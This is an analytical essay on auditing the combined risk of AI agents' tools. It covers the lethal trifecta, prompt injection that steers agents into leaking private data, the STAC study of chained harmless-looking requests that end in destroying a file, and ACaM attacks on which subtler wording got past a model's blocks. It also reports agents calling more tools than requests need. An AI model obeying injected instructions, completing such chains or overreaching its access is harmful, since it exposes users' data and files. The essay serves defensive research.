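A tool's risk grade has to fit the most dangerous thing it can do, so a cautious grader will mark a database tool as high-risk. A person must then approve every query, including the harmless ones that make up most of the work, and people who approve harmless requests all day stop reading them. Willison describes a test of this, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. The researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent, and at one point replaced an ordinary permission request with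 a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic mode, which decides on requests without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Anthropic's result suggests that this helps little if the requests are frequent. A more reliable fix is to divide the broad tool into narrow ones, such as one that looks up a single order, or to connect it through a read-only database account. Either change makes the agent less flexible, and deployers usually choose the broad tool for its flexibility.

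### Risk that depends on the other tools

Even narrow tools with well-checked arguments can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known example for agents. An agent has the trifecta if it can see private data, is exposed to content that an attacker might have written, and can send information to the outside world.

The combination is dangerous because language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may obey it, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to leak, no untrusted content through which the attacker can reach it, or no outside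 connection for sending the data.

Each ability is ordinary, and an assistant that answers email needs all three. They can come from separate tools, written by people who didn't know about each other, or from a single tool. Willison describes a server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read private code and public comments, which anyone can write, and could publish changes where an outsider would see them.

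In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that a tool for searching email "isn't safe or dangerous on its own". Its risk depends on the agent's other tools, so hints attached to one tool cannot reveal it. Because users routinely combine tools from several servers, the maintainers regard risk as a property of the whole session.

Grades for individual tools can miss harmful combinations. Iyer and Babu measure an agent's exposure by adding up the penalties for all the tools it can see, with 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. An agent that can search a mailbox and fetch web pages scores 0, because both tools only read. But together the two tools supply the whole trifecta. The mailbox is private, strangers can write both emails and web pages, and fetching a page sends the site's operator a request that can carry information out. Iyer and Babu acknowledge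 that their grades do not capture tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

The hints do slightly better, because the web tool would have the open-world hint, which a client could use as a warning. But an honest author would also mark both tools as read-only, so a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run them without asking. The mailbox tool might not have the open-world hint, because OpenAI's guidance lets developers mark a tool as closed if it is limited to a private account. That would be misleading for a mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

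A more carefully chosen list cannot always solve the problem. A list A permits the sequence of tools t₁, t₂, …, tₙ exactly when every tᵢ is in A. The decision depends only on which tools appear in the sequence, not on their order or on what the agent has read along the way. Suppose the agent's work requires both a and b, and harm follows if it uses b after a. No list can allow the work and prevent the harm, because any list that contains both tools also permits using b after a. Programs can combine in this way too, and there is a formal proof that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

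A deployer therefore has to give up one of the tools or adopt a rule that takes account of earlier calls. OpenAI chose to give up some capability in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in 2026 for people at unusual risk. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, which OpenAI's security chief says makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful. As an example of the other approach, the protocol's maintainers describe a rule that keeps both kinds of tool available but blocks open-world tools once the agent has accessed private data during the session.

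Both remedies began with someone asking how data could be stolen and working backwards to the tools involved, as an auditor of outcomes would. But the trifecta is still a list, with only one entry, and it covers only data theft. The accounts agent that adds a fake supplier and then approves its invoice could lose a great deal of money without any private data leaving the company. A deployer who checked only for the trifecta would miss this risk, just as someone writing a denylist can overlook a dangerous tool.

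### An experiment with chains of tool calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, tested whether agents notice when a series of ordinary requests leads to harm. In one example, an agent manages a user's files, which include a patent application. The attacker asks the agent to compress the application into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to free some space by deleting all the ZIP files. The last request would be reasonable in a folder of old downloads, but here it destroys the only remaining copy of the application.

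The study assumes that the attacker can talk to the agent as a user would, for example through a compromised or shared account. The attacker knows which tools the agent has and what data it works with but cannot see the model's internal workings or the developer's instructions to it. The attacker can adapt to the agent's replies but cannot alter the tools or plant text in their results.

The researchers used software to produce 483 cases in simulated settings that included banking, travel and office work. Each case had a chain of two to six tool calls, and the software checked that every chain could run. All calls except the last had to look harmless. Each agent tested received a record in which the earlier calls had already been made, and the attacker then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last one. Li, He and colleagues argue that this is realistic because someone with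 control of an account might be able to fake its history.

Across eight agents built on different models, the attack succeeded in an average of 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three. After three turns, its success rate was above 90% for seven of the agents. It was 77.8% for the eighth, which used Magistral Small, mainly because that agent sometimes failed to carry out the task. Agents clearly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

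These results are weaker evidence about harmless steps than they appear, because the last call in each chain is designed to be harmful in its context. An agent that checked the contents of the ZIP files could have refused the final request without recognizing the earlier ones as part of a plan. The bZx attack had no such step, since each contract would have had to reject an ordinary transaction to stop it.

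The earlier steps may also have mattered less than the headline figure suggests. In the four most complex settings, a single request for the harmful action, with no history before it, worked in 72.8% of cases, compared with 95.1% for the full method. Some of that difference may also come from the additional turns, because the single request gave the attacker only one attempt.

In the patent application example, a list would have flagged the deletion of files, which is destructive by any grading, and a client that followed MCP's hints would have asked for confirmation. But it would have asked the user, who is the attacker in this study. Confirmation protects against an attacker who controls an account only if someone other than the attacker has to give it.

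The researchers tested defenses that give the agent additional instructions. The most effective at first asked the agent to consider the whole conversation and weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call before making it. For an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this lowered the attack success rate after one turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. After three turns the rate was back up to 86.7%, only 6.7 points lower than without the defense. With the same instructions, the rate for three other models was between 70.6% and 78.1% after one turn. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks remained more effective over three turns, keeping the rate for GPT-4.1 to 78.1%.

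Attackers without inside knowledge succeeded much less often. In a smaller test, the agent had real file and web-browsing tools, and the attacker could see only the tools' descriptions. The attack succeeded 35.5% of the time when the software prepared and checked a chain in advance, and 12.5% when the attacker had to improvise. This is better evidence that the chain itself helps the attack succeed, though the comparison covers only 32 tasks. Li, He and colleagues regard the high figure from the main test as an upper bound for an attacker with full knowledge, and 35.5% as a lower bound for an outsider.

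The exact percentages are uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to help plan the attacks and to judge whether each one succeeded. They also ran each test only once, so small differences between the defenses may be due to chance.

The models are also old, released between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and newer ones resist at least some attacks far better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three newer Claude models running in automatic mode, and none succeeded. Those attacks hid instructions in material that the agent read. In STAC, the instructions come from the user's own account, so an agent has much more reason to obey them. This test therefore doesn't show how current models would respond to STAC.

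### What lists can still do

Lists are still useful, because removing a tool can never add to what an agent can reach. If A′ is a shorter list drawn from A, then A permits every sequence that A′ permits, so the harm potential H(A′) is at most H(A), and may equal it. For example, taking the calendar away from the accounts agent would leave it just as able to empty the $400,000 account.

Short tool lists also make outcomes easier to audit. Cutting an agent's tools from 20 to 6 reduces the possible sequences of five calls from 3.2 million to 7,776, few enough for software to search them all if the arguments are simple.

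Restricting an agent's tools can make attacks less likely to succeed. Li, Cao and Xiao tested a simple defense that limits the agent to a set of tools chosen for the task. With the model Qwen3-max, it cut the success rate of prompt injection from 21.2% to 1.5% on one standard set of tests. On another set, where the attacks develop over many steps, the rate fell from 76.3% to 40.4%, so many attacks still succeeded. The defense also made the agent less useful. On the first set, the agent completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, down from 66.3% without the defense.

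Lists can help even when there is no attacker, because agents often use more tools than a task requires. A banking agent asked for a balance may also fetch the transaction history. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured this with 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, including banking and healthcare. For each request, they worked out the smallest set of tools that would answer it, then counted the tools that seven models called.

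Every model called more tools than necessary, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many as it needed, averaging about 1.7. Vague requests were the main cause. The models stayed close to the minimum on precise requests but called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed on vague ones. People who reviewed 340 of the unnecessary calls judged 71.2% of them unwanted and 11.8% wanted.

Telling the models exactly which tools they were permitted to use lowered the average ratio to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. No other instruction in the study substantially reduced unnecessary calls without causing the models to skip necessary ones. For example, telling the models to ask for clarification lowered the ratio to 1.09, but they then called only 74% of the tools they needed. That figure is low partly because a model received no credit if it asked a question instead of acting.

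The list worked because it contained only the tools each request required, which people had worked out beforehand. When Zhang and colleagues added tools that the request did not require, the number of unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools. Most real lists have many extra tools because a company usually writes one list for an agent's whole job. A customer-service agent that handles refunds, address changes and complaints will need only a few of its tools for any one request.

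The agent instead had to justify each planned tool call by pointing to the user's words, and then drop the calls it could not justify. This reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%, although the agent also skipped more of the tools it needed. Most of the reduction came from dropping the unjustified calls. When the agent only had to write justifications, it made more unnecessary calls than before.

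A list that allows only the tools a task needs still permits a dangerous combination if the task needs every part of it. Suppose a customer emails a question about their account, and an employee asks the agent to reply. The agent has to read the email, look up the account and send a message. Those three tools form the lethal trifecta. The deployer can't remove any of them without preventing the reply, but could restrict the reply to the customer's own address or cap how much the agent can send or spend.

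## Computing what a set of permissions can reach

The lethal trifecta is one harmful combination of permissions that someone happened to notice. To find the others, an auditor needs a method for working out everything a set of permissions makes possible. Computer scientists began looking for such a method in the 1970s, while designing operating systems that many people could share.

### Whether a right can leak

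Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell holds the user's or program's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects.

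In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so owns both. An owner may give other people any right except ownership, and Sam lets Joe run Code and read Data. Before doing this, Sam might want to know whether those rights could spread any further. The general form of this question, which became known as the safety question, is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that did not already contain it.

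The answer for any useful system is yes, because owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing the trusted users from the table first, so that the answer covers only what everyone else can do without their help. Someone auditing an AI agent could likewise remove the managers who may properly grant access, and keep the agent and anyone who can send it an email.

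Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They showed that such commands can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a user in the table. One right marks the symbol in the cell, another marks the machine's current state and position, and ownership links each user to the next to keep the cells in order. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore tell whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

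The result rules out any single method that works for all systems, but an auditor usually has a particular system to examine and may well be able to prove that it is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to programming languages, where people prove that particular languages have unambiguous grammars even though no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous.

They also looked for simpler systems in which an algorithm would always work, with little success. They found such an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but these systems are too limited to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about these single-operation systems, but the undecidability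 result still stands.

A real computer can hold only a limited number of files, so the question can be answered in principle. Harrison and colleagues showed that answering it can still be hard. Even if no command can create anything, the known methods may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

### Simpler rules that give an answer

The alternative was to fix a set of commands in advance that would be easier to analyze. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, and that informal arguments often miss what an adversary could exploit. Their work led to the take-grant model, in which users and objects are points and rights are labeled arrows between them.

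The model has four rules. A user with the "take" right over something can copy any right it holds. A user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user holds. Users can also create new objects and give up their own rights.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, works through a case that can be retold with three people. Ann may grant rights to Carl, and Carl may grant rights to Ben. Ann has no right over Ben and cannot take anything from Carl. Ann can still acquire Carl's right in four steps:

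1. Ann creates a folder, with both take and grant rights over it.
2. Ann gives Carl the grant right over the folder.
3. Carl grants the folder the right over Ben.
4. Ann takes that right from the folder.

Each step follows the rules. Someone checking Ann's permissions at the start would have found only a right to give things to Carl.

A simple test predicts such transfers. If all the points are users and everyone cooperates, a right can spread from its holder to anyone connected to them by a chain of take or grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. If the diagram also includes passive objects such as files, the condition is more complicated, but a computer can still check it in time proportional to the size of the diagram. This holds even though users can create as many new objects as they like. Like Miller's topology-based bound, the test assumes that everyone passes on whatever they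 can, so it can also raise false alarms.

Carl might not want to help, so Snyder also defined theft, in which a user acquires a right without any original holder granting it. A holder may still contribute in other ways, for instance after being tricked. Snyder then worked out the smallest number of users who must act for someone to acquire a given right. That number helps in checking separation of duties, as long as two agents that obey the same forged email count as one.

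Information can also move without any transfer of rights. If one user can write to a file and another can read it, the first can pass messages to the second. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives conditions for such flows, including flows from someone who does not want to release the information.

Bishop cites a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo about systems that never delete anything. An algorithm can always answer the safety question for these systems if each command checks for only one right, but no algorithm can answer it for all of them if a command may check for two rights at once. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from actions that have more than one requirement, such as the supplier fraud.

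### Attack graphs

Network security specialists made these ideas practical with attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take through an organisation's computers. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Phillips and Swiler described a tool that could examine the risk to one asset or explore all possible consequences of a successful attack. An outcome audit can likewise work backwards from a loss or forwards from the permissions.

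Early attack graphs grew too fast as networks got larger. If each point represents the state of the whole network, and an intruder may or may not hold each of 30 privileges, there are over a billion possible states. Ou, Boyer and McQueen noted in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* that a pioneering tool of this kind had trouble with networks of moderate size.

Later tools used one point for each privilege and assumed that an intruder never loses a privilege. The 30 privileges then need only 30 points, because the order in which the intruder gained them no longer matters. Ou (2005) built such a tool, MulVAL, using Datalog, a language of if-then rules. A short set of rules describes how attacks work in general. For example, one rule might be that an intruder who can reach a server and knows of a flaw in it can take control of it. An ordinary Datalog program combines these rules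 with facts about a particular network.

Specialists also knew that a network could be unsafe even when each computer in it was safe on its own. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) concerns networks of computers that have each passed a security review. An opponent may be able to move data through several of these computers to somewhere it should never go, while defeating only computers too weak to be trusted with the whole transfer.

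### Closing a set of capabilities

In March 2026 Cosimo Spera applied this kind of reasoning to AI agents. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) uses it to examine customer-service agents, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) sets out its mathematics.

The auditor first lists capabilities, which are things an agent might be able to do, such as reading a bill. Some are forbidden. The auditor then writes rules for how capabilities lead to others. Each rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of results T. It applies only when the agent has every capability in S, and it then gives the agent every capability in T. Spera calls such a rule a hyperedge because it connects groups of capabilities, while an ordinary arrow connects one capability to another.

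Let A be the capabilities that an agent starts with. The closure of A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can obtain by applying the rules as often as possible. A computer finds it in rounds:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with the results T of every rule whose preconditions S are all in Cᵢ

The process stops when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one capability, so with n capabilities it stops within n rounds. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, the agent is safe exactly when cl(A) contains no member of F.

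Spera's smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The supplier fraud fits this pattern if u₁ is adding a supplier, u₂ is approving an invoice and f is paying a supplier that does not exist. An agent with only u₁ cannot trigger the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and the agent is safe. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents together are unsafe.

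This one case proves what Spera calls the non-compositionality of safety: two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The theorem would fail if every rule had a single precondition. An auditor could then trace any outcome back along a chain to one starting capability, which means that

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B).

In such a system, auditing tools one at a time would be enough, provided the auditor followed each tool's consequences to the end. Auditing them together is therefore necessary only if some rules require several conditions to hold at once.

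### A worked example from a telephone company

Spera's main example is a telephone company's customer service, with 12 capabilities and six rules. Two capabilities are forbidden: changing a customer's payment method or amount, and exporting account data in bulk. None of the six rules produces the first.

| Rule | Preconditions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify a request | Read billing history; view the service catalogue |
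| 2 | Classify a request; look up a customer | Read payment details |
| 3 | Read billing history; check credit eligibility | Apply a credit |
| 4 | View the service catalogue; check service eligibility | Add or upgrade a service |
| 5 | Look up a customer | Log a dispute; check credit eligibility; check service eligibility |
| 6 | Read billing history; read payment details | Export account data in bulk (forbidden) |

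The billing agent starts with five capabilities. It can classify requests, look up customers, read billing history, log disputes and check credit eligibility. The rounds then go as follows.

| Round | Rules that add something | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | View the service catalogue; read payment details; apply a credit; check service eligibility |
| 2 | 4, 6 | Add or upgrade a service; export account data in bulk |
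| 3 | None | None |

The billing agent can reach a forbidden capability in two rounds, without help from any other agent. Yet Spera describes it as safe and gives its closure as only six capabilities, none of them forbidden. That list omits the results of several rules that should have fired. It also conflicts with a correct remark elsewhere in the same work that this agent can add services on its own.

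Spera's other two agents, one for services and one for payments, have the same problem. Both can classify requests and look up customers, which is enough to reach the bulk export, yet Spera calls them safe. All three agents were unsafe before they were combined, so they cannot illustrate the theorem. Spera again calls the billing and payment agents safe in the later work.

The table does contain a correct example. Suppose one agent can only read billing history and another can only read payment details. Neither can fire any rule alone, but together they can fire rule 6.

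The mistake does not affect the theorem, which the three-capability example still proves, but it weakens confidence in the rest of the analysis. So does the proof of one of Spera's propositions about the telephone company. Partway through that proof, Spera finds that the proposition is false for the two agents it names, then tries other agents until a pair works. The mistake over the billing agent is also a fair argument for Spera's method, because a short program would have found the forbidden outcome that a person applying six rules by hand missed.

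### Fast and slow calculations

Such a program would keep a count of each rule's missing preconditions. Whenever the agent gains a capability, the program lowers the count of every rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its count reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. For the telephone company, that is 12 + 6 × 2, or about 24 basic steps.

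The computation takes little work even when an agent has millions of possible sequences of calls, because the program doesn't need to examine them. In this framework, an agent keeps every capability it gains, so the order of the calls doesn't change the final set. The list of capabilities is also fixed. In the systems that Harrison and colleagues studied, commands could keep creating new users, which gave their imitation Turing machine its unlimited tape. Spera's rules can have several preconditions without causing the same difficulty, because they can never produce a capability that is not on the list. The framework is harder to apply to an agent that can open new accounts, start other agents or write its own tools, because the auditor has to list in advance every kind of thing it might create.

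Checking a team of agents is just as quick. The auditor puts all their capabilities into one set and computes its closure. If somebody later adds a tool, the program can update the closure by recalculating only what the new rules affect. Spera shows this using established methods for Datalog.

An auditor may also want to know which combinations cause the trouble. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that leads to something forbidden but would become safe if any one member were removed. The lethal trifecta is a set of this kind. The telephone company has five:

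- classifying requests and looking up customers
- classifying requests and reading payment details
- reading billing history and reading payment details
- exporting account data in bulk
- changing payments

The last two have only one member each because the capability is itself forbidden.

A program can efficiently decide whether a given set of capabilities is a minimal unsafe set. For a set of ten, it computes the closure to confirm that the set is unsafe, then removes each capability in turn and checks that the remaining nine are safe. That takes 11 closures, each of them fast to compute. The program need not remove two or more capabilities at once, because any part of a safe set is also safe. Spera states that this decision problem is coNP-complete, which would put it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Since this problem has one, the claim could be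 correct only if every other problem in the family had one too.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be impractical because there may be too many. Suppose a fraud has 20 stages, all of them necessary, and the agent has two different tools for each stage. Any choice of one tool per stage is a minimal unsafe set, so just 40 tools produce 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million. An auditor can still quickly determine whether the agent is safe, but a complete list of forbidden combinations would be too long for people to use.

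### How common joint preconditions are

Spera's main evidence about real tool use comes from 900 recorded sequences of tool calls in two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one joint precondition appeared in 42.6% of the sequences (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

In ToolBench, software identified the joint preconditions. Two people labeled a tenth of those sequences by hand and largely agreed, but their agreement does not rule out systematic errors by the software. TaskBench's figure is more reliable because the benchmark already included a map of how its tools depend on one another. When Spera published the results, checks on two further benchmarks were still to come.

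Joint preconditions are common in these benchmarks, so an auditor who followed each tool separately would misunderstand many of the tasks. But the 42.6% figure does not show that any of the sequences were dangerous. Most joint preconditions are harmless, such as needing both a date and a destination to book a flight. The benchmarks test whether agents can complete tasks, and Spera did not measure how often two safe sets of tools could reach something harmful when combined.

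Spera's later work blurs this distinction. It presents the same percentage as a result from the telephone company's customer-service sessions, although the data came from public benchmarks. It also describes certain planning errors as cases in which two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden. In the original test, such an error meant only that a planner had taken a step before all its preconditions were met. That would make an agent unreliable, but not necessarily harmful.

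A low figure would not have been reassuring either, because each sequence contains only the tools an agent used for one task, and harm potential depends on everything the agent could have used. One harmful rule is enough to make harm possible, however rare such rules may be.

*Unsafe Only in Combination* offers evidence closer to actual harm. It describes a way to estimate how much risk the whole lethal trifecta adds beyond the separate risks of its parts, by comparing matched versions of existing security tests that differ in their combinations of capabilities. The paper also treats unsafe combinations as weighted hyperedges and changes tool calls that would complete one. Across three sets of tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. That is good evidence that blocking known combinations stops attacks, but it does not show that the method can find combinations nobody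 has described.

### What the framework leaves out

Spera acknowledges that the link between such rules and logic is classical, and presents the rules' exact equivalence to a simple form of Datalog as the new contribution. MulVAL was already using Datalog rules to trace attacks through networks in 2005. Relying on old mathematics is mostly an advantage because its methods are well tested, but it means the framework's value depends on how well it describes agents.

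Spera also has a commercial interest in the answer, as an employee of Minerva CQ, a customer-service AI company. Spera estimates that the approach could be worth a net $20.7 million a year in the telephone company example, but states that the estimate rests on assumptions and includes no measurements from a working deployment.

The framework also assumes that an agent never uses up or loses a capability. An agent with $100 could buy either of two $100 items but not both, yet its closure would contain both purchases. The same assumption means that the framework leaves out the effect of some useful safeguards. For example, the rule that blocks open-world tools once an agent has read private data takes away a capability, and Spera acknowledges that the framework cannot represent this directly. The closure would still contain both the private data and the outside channel. Such errors are false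 alarms, which waste time and may lead a company to restrict an agent needlessly, but they don't cause it to miss a danger.

The absence of amounts is more serious because it can cause errors in either direction. For example, the accounts agent is allowed to approve invoices of up to $5,000. Approving invoices is a single capability, and the agent has it whether it can approve one invoice or 80, so the closure is the same whether the possible loss is $5,000 or $400,000.

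The later attack on bZx shows the problem more clearly. bZx required collateral worth 1.5 times the loan, and the attack made money because the attacker's purchases raised the collateral's price to more than 1.5 times its real value. If the exchanges had been so large that the same purchases raised the price by only 20%, the attacker could have borrowed only 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the collateral's real value, and would have lost money by abandoning it.

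The real attack and this unprofitable version use the same functions, available to the same people. An auditor using Spera's framework would have to decide whether to include a rule that a flash loan, the purchases and a secured loan together produce a theft from the lenders. The rule would flag the unprofitable version as a theft too, but without it the framework would miss the real attack. No rule of this form can separate the two cases, because they differ in the size of the exchanges.

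An auditor can represent simple amounts by adding capabilities by hand. For the accounts agent, this would mean 80 extra capabilities, one for each $5,000 step in the total paid out, with a rule leading from each to the next. The closure would then reach the full $400,000. If the company capped spending at $10,000, the auditor would stop after the second capability. This works because the total paid out can only rise.

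A closure keeps everything it has reached, but prices and balances can fall as well as rise. In the pool of ether and wrapped bitcoin described earlier, one purchase moved the price from one ether per bitcoin to four. The closure would contain both prices, so a trader would appear able to buy at the low price and sell at the high one forever. The auditor could avoid this by treating every possible combination of balances as a separate state, but the number of states would then explode, as it did in the early attack graphs. Bartoletti and colleagues' definitions of the largest possible loss account for an adversary's wealth, but such calculations are harder.

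A missing rule is the most dangerous error, because it makes an unsafe agent look safe. Bishop calls a model safe if its rules lead to nothing forbidden, and a system secure only if the real software also behaves as the model does. Computing a closure can show that the model is safe but not that the system is secure, because that depends on how well the auditor can extract the rules from the software.

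The most important rules may be the hardest to find, because they can link separate services, as in the bZx attack. A missing rule, like a gap in a denylist, inconveniences nobody, so it may go unnoticed. If rule 6 were missing from the telephone company's table, all three of Spera's agents would pass the test, and the calculation would not reveal the omission.

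## Finding out what a real agent's tools can do

An auditor has to know what each of an agent's tools does before computing which outcomes the agent can reach. In the telephone company example, a table of six rules gave this information. A real agent comes with no such table, so the auditor has to build one from the software.

### Descriptions and better evidence

The quickest way to build the table is to read the tools' names and descriptions, which the agent's language model also uses to choose a tool. But descriptions can be incomplete. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described only as writing text to a file, but also sends the text's size to an outside metrics service. A programmer working on secret code may not want any such traffic.

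Agents do not check that a tool's description matches its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found widespread mismatches, including undeclared side effects like the metrics report. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *ACaM* that studies of this problem have found mismatches in 10% to 13% of cases. Some may be deliberate, but a developer can also cause one by changing the code and forgetting to update the description. The hints that servers attach to their tools are no more reliable, because the same developers write them.

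A tool's effects can also depend on the permissions it runs with. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a server whose tools were meant to work within one code repository. An attacker who influenced a file path could make the tools disclose a file from elsewhere on the computer, using one call to select the file and another to return its contents. The same code could not have disclosed the file if the server program had run under an account without permission to read it.

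An auditor therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Which files, programs and outside services a tool can use | What those services do with a request |
| Configuration | Which tools the agent has, and any limits on their use | Whether every route to an outcome passes through those limits |
| Credentials | Whose account a tool acts through | What that account may do |
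| Account settings | The account's rights and spending limits | How other people and programs respond |

For the accounts agent, the code might show that the invoice tool accepts any amount, and the configuration might require review for amounts above $5,000. The credentials might give access to a bank account holding $400,000. If the bank caps payments from that account at $50,000 a day, a limit that can't be found in the agent's code, the agent can cause at most $50,000 in daily payments from it.

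### How ACaM reads an agent's code

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM published ACaM (Automated Capability Modeling) in November 2026. It analyzes the source code of an agent written in Python to work out what the whole agent could access, leak or pass on. It mostly uses static analysis, which examines code without running it and considers all the ways the program could run, including ones that never occurred in testing.

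Santra and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has two tools. One fetches news headlines, using a secret key to identify itself to the news service, and leaves the key in memory that the agent's tools share. The other synchronizes the user's preferences by sending everything in that memory to a preferences server. Each tool looks harmless, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

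ACaM first maps the agent's parts and the channels that carry data between them, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. In the example, the key's source is secret because its name identifies it as a credential, the network is public, and the shared memory starts as internal. A language model also proposes a label for each channel, and ACaM keeps the more sensitive label.

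The static analysis then follows the data. When the news tool writes the key into shared memory, the label on that memory entry rises from internal to secret, so the analysis records that the preferences tool reads a secret. ACaM traces untrusted data separately. The headlines aren't secret, but they could contain a planted instruction, so ACaM checks whether they can reach the agent's language model.

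For each part of the agent, ACaM fills in 19 standard properties, such as whether the part reads credentials, contacts outside services or runs other programs. Most can be read directly from the code, and a language model fills in those that depend on what the code means. For example, a check on the user's role and a check on the user's language can have the same structure, but only the role check controls access. The model also classifies sending a key somewhere as either a leak or an ordinary login. In the example, it classifies the news tool's use of the key as a login.

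What a tool can do sometimes depends on another part of the agent. For example, the preferences tool leaks a secret only if the news tool has put one into shared memory, so the model records that condition. ACaM then checks these conditions in repeated rounds until nothing changes, much like computing a closure. Here the condition holds, so the preferences tool can leak a secret.

The model may not change anything that static analysis has established from the code. Santra and colleagues give three reasons: language models can invent facts, they lose track of intermediate steps in long chains, and they tend to rely on a tool's description, which an attacker may have falsified. ACaM therefore presents those values to the model as final and recalculates them after every call to the model.

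This rule cannot correct every error. If the model mistakes a leak for a login, the code may contain nothing that shows the misreading. The model also reviews the proposed list of channels before the tracing begins and is allowed to reject entries as false positives, so a real channel that it wrongly rejects could drop out of the analysis.

The result is a graph of the agent's parts and channels, with arrows for calls and data flows. An ordinary program searches the graph for nine patterns of dangerous path. In the example, it finds the path from the stored key through the news tool, the shared memory and the preferences tool to the preferences server. When ACaM cannot interpret a piece of code, it marks the property as unknown, so obscure code is not treated as safe.

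### How accurate ACaM is

Santra and colleagues labeled the properties of 24 agents by hand and compared ACaM's results with their labels. Ten were real agents, and the other 14 were copies of these with hidden leaks added. ACaM's average F1 score was 0.983. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method reports capabilities that don't exist or misses ones that do. Static analysis alone scored 0.934. Language models alone scored 0.814, even though the researchers counted the best of 12 setups for each agent.

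Adding the language model helped most with the hidden leaks, where it raised the score from 0.923 to 0.993. On the unaltered agents, the score rose from 0.944 to 0.973.

The researchers also tested whether ACaM could reconstruct each hidden leak from its source to its exit. It scored 0.980 out of 1, against 0.903 for the better of two language models working alone. The models usually identified the secret and where it went, but 40% of the time they failed to give the full sequence of calls connecting the two, which is the most important part for an audit of combinations. ACaM failed to give it 7% of the time.

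These scores may be too favourable, because the researchers added the leaks themselves and the 14 altered agents derive from the same ten. A harder test used 43 unmodified agents from public repositories, averaging about six tools each. ACaM found 123 critical paths, of which 107 could let an attacker run code and 16 exposed credentials. The researchers checked by hand that each path existed. Separate calls to the same language model that ACaM uses confirmed about 1,800 less severe paths. In nearly all of these, outside text could reach the agent's model and carry a planted instruction.

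The researchers then built working attacks for ten of the findings and ran them on local copies. All ten worked against a model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt attempts, but all ten succeeded with subtler wording. More capable models, which the researchers did not test, might have resisted some of them. But a better model would not have helped in two of the cases, because the attacker's code runs as the agent starts up, before the model makes any decision.

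Six of the ten attacks relied at least partly on properties that the language model had proposed for the particular agent, beyond the standard 19. The accuracy test did not score those properties, so the 0.983 figure does not cover a part of ACaM that mattered in most of the confirmed attacks. There was no complete list of dangerous paths in the 43 agents, so nobody knows how many ACaM missed.

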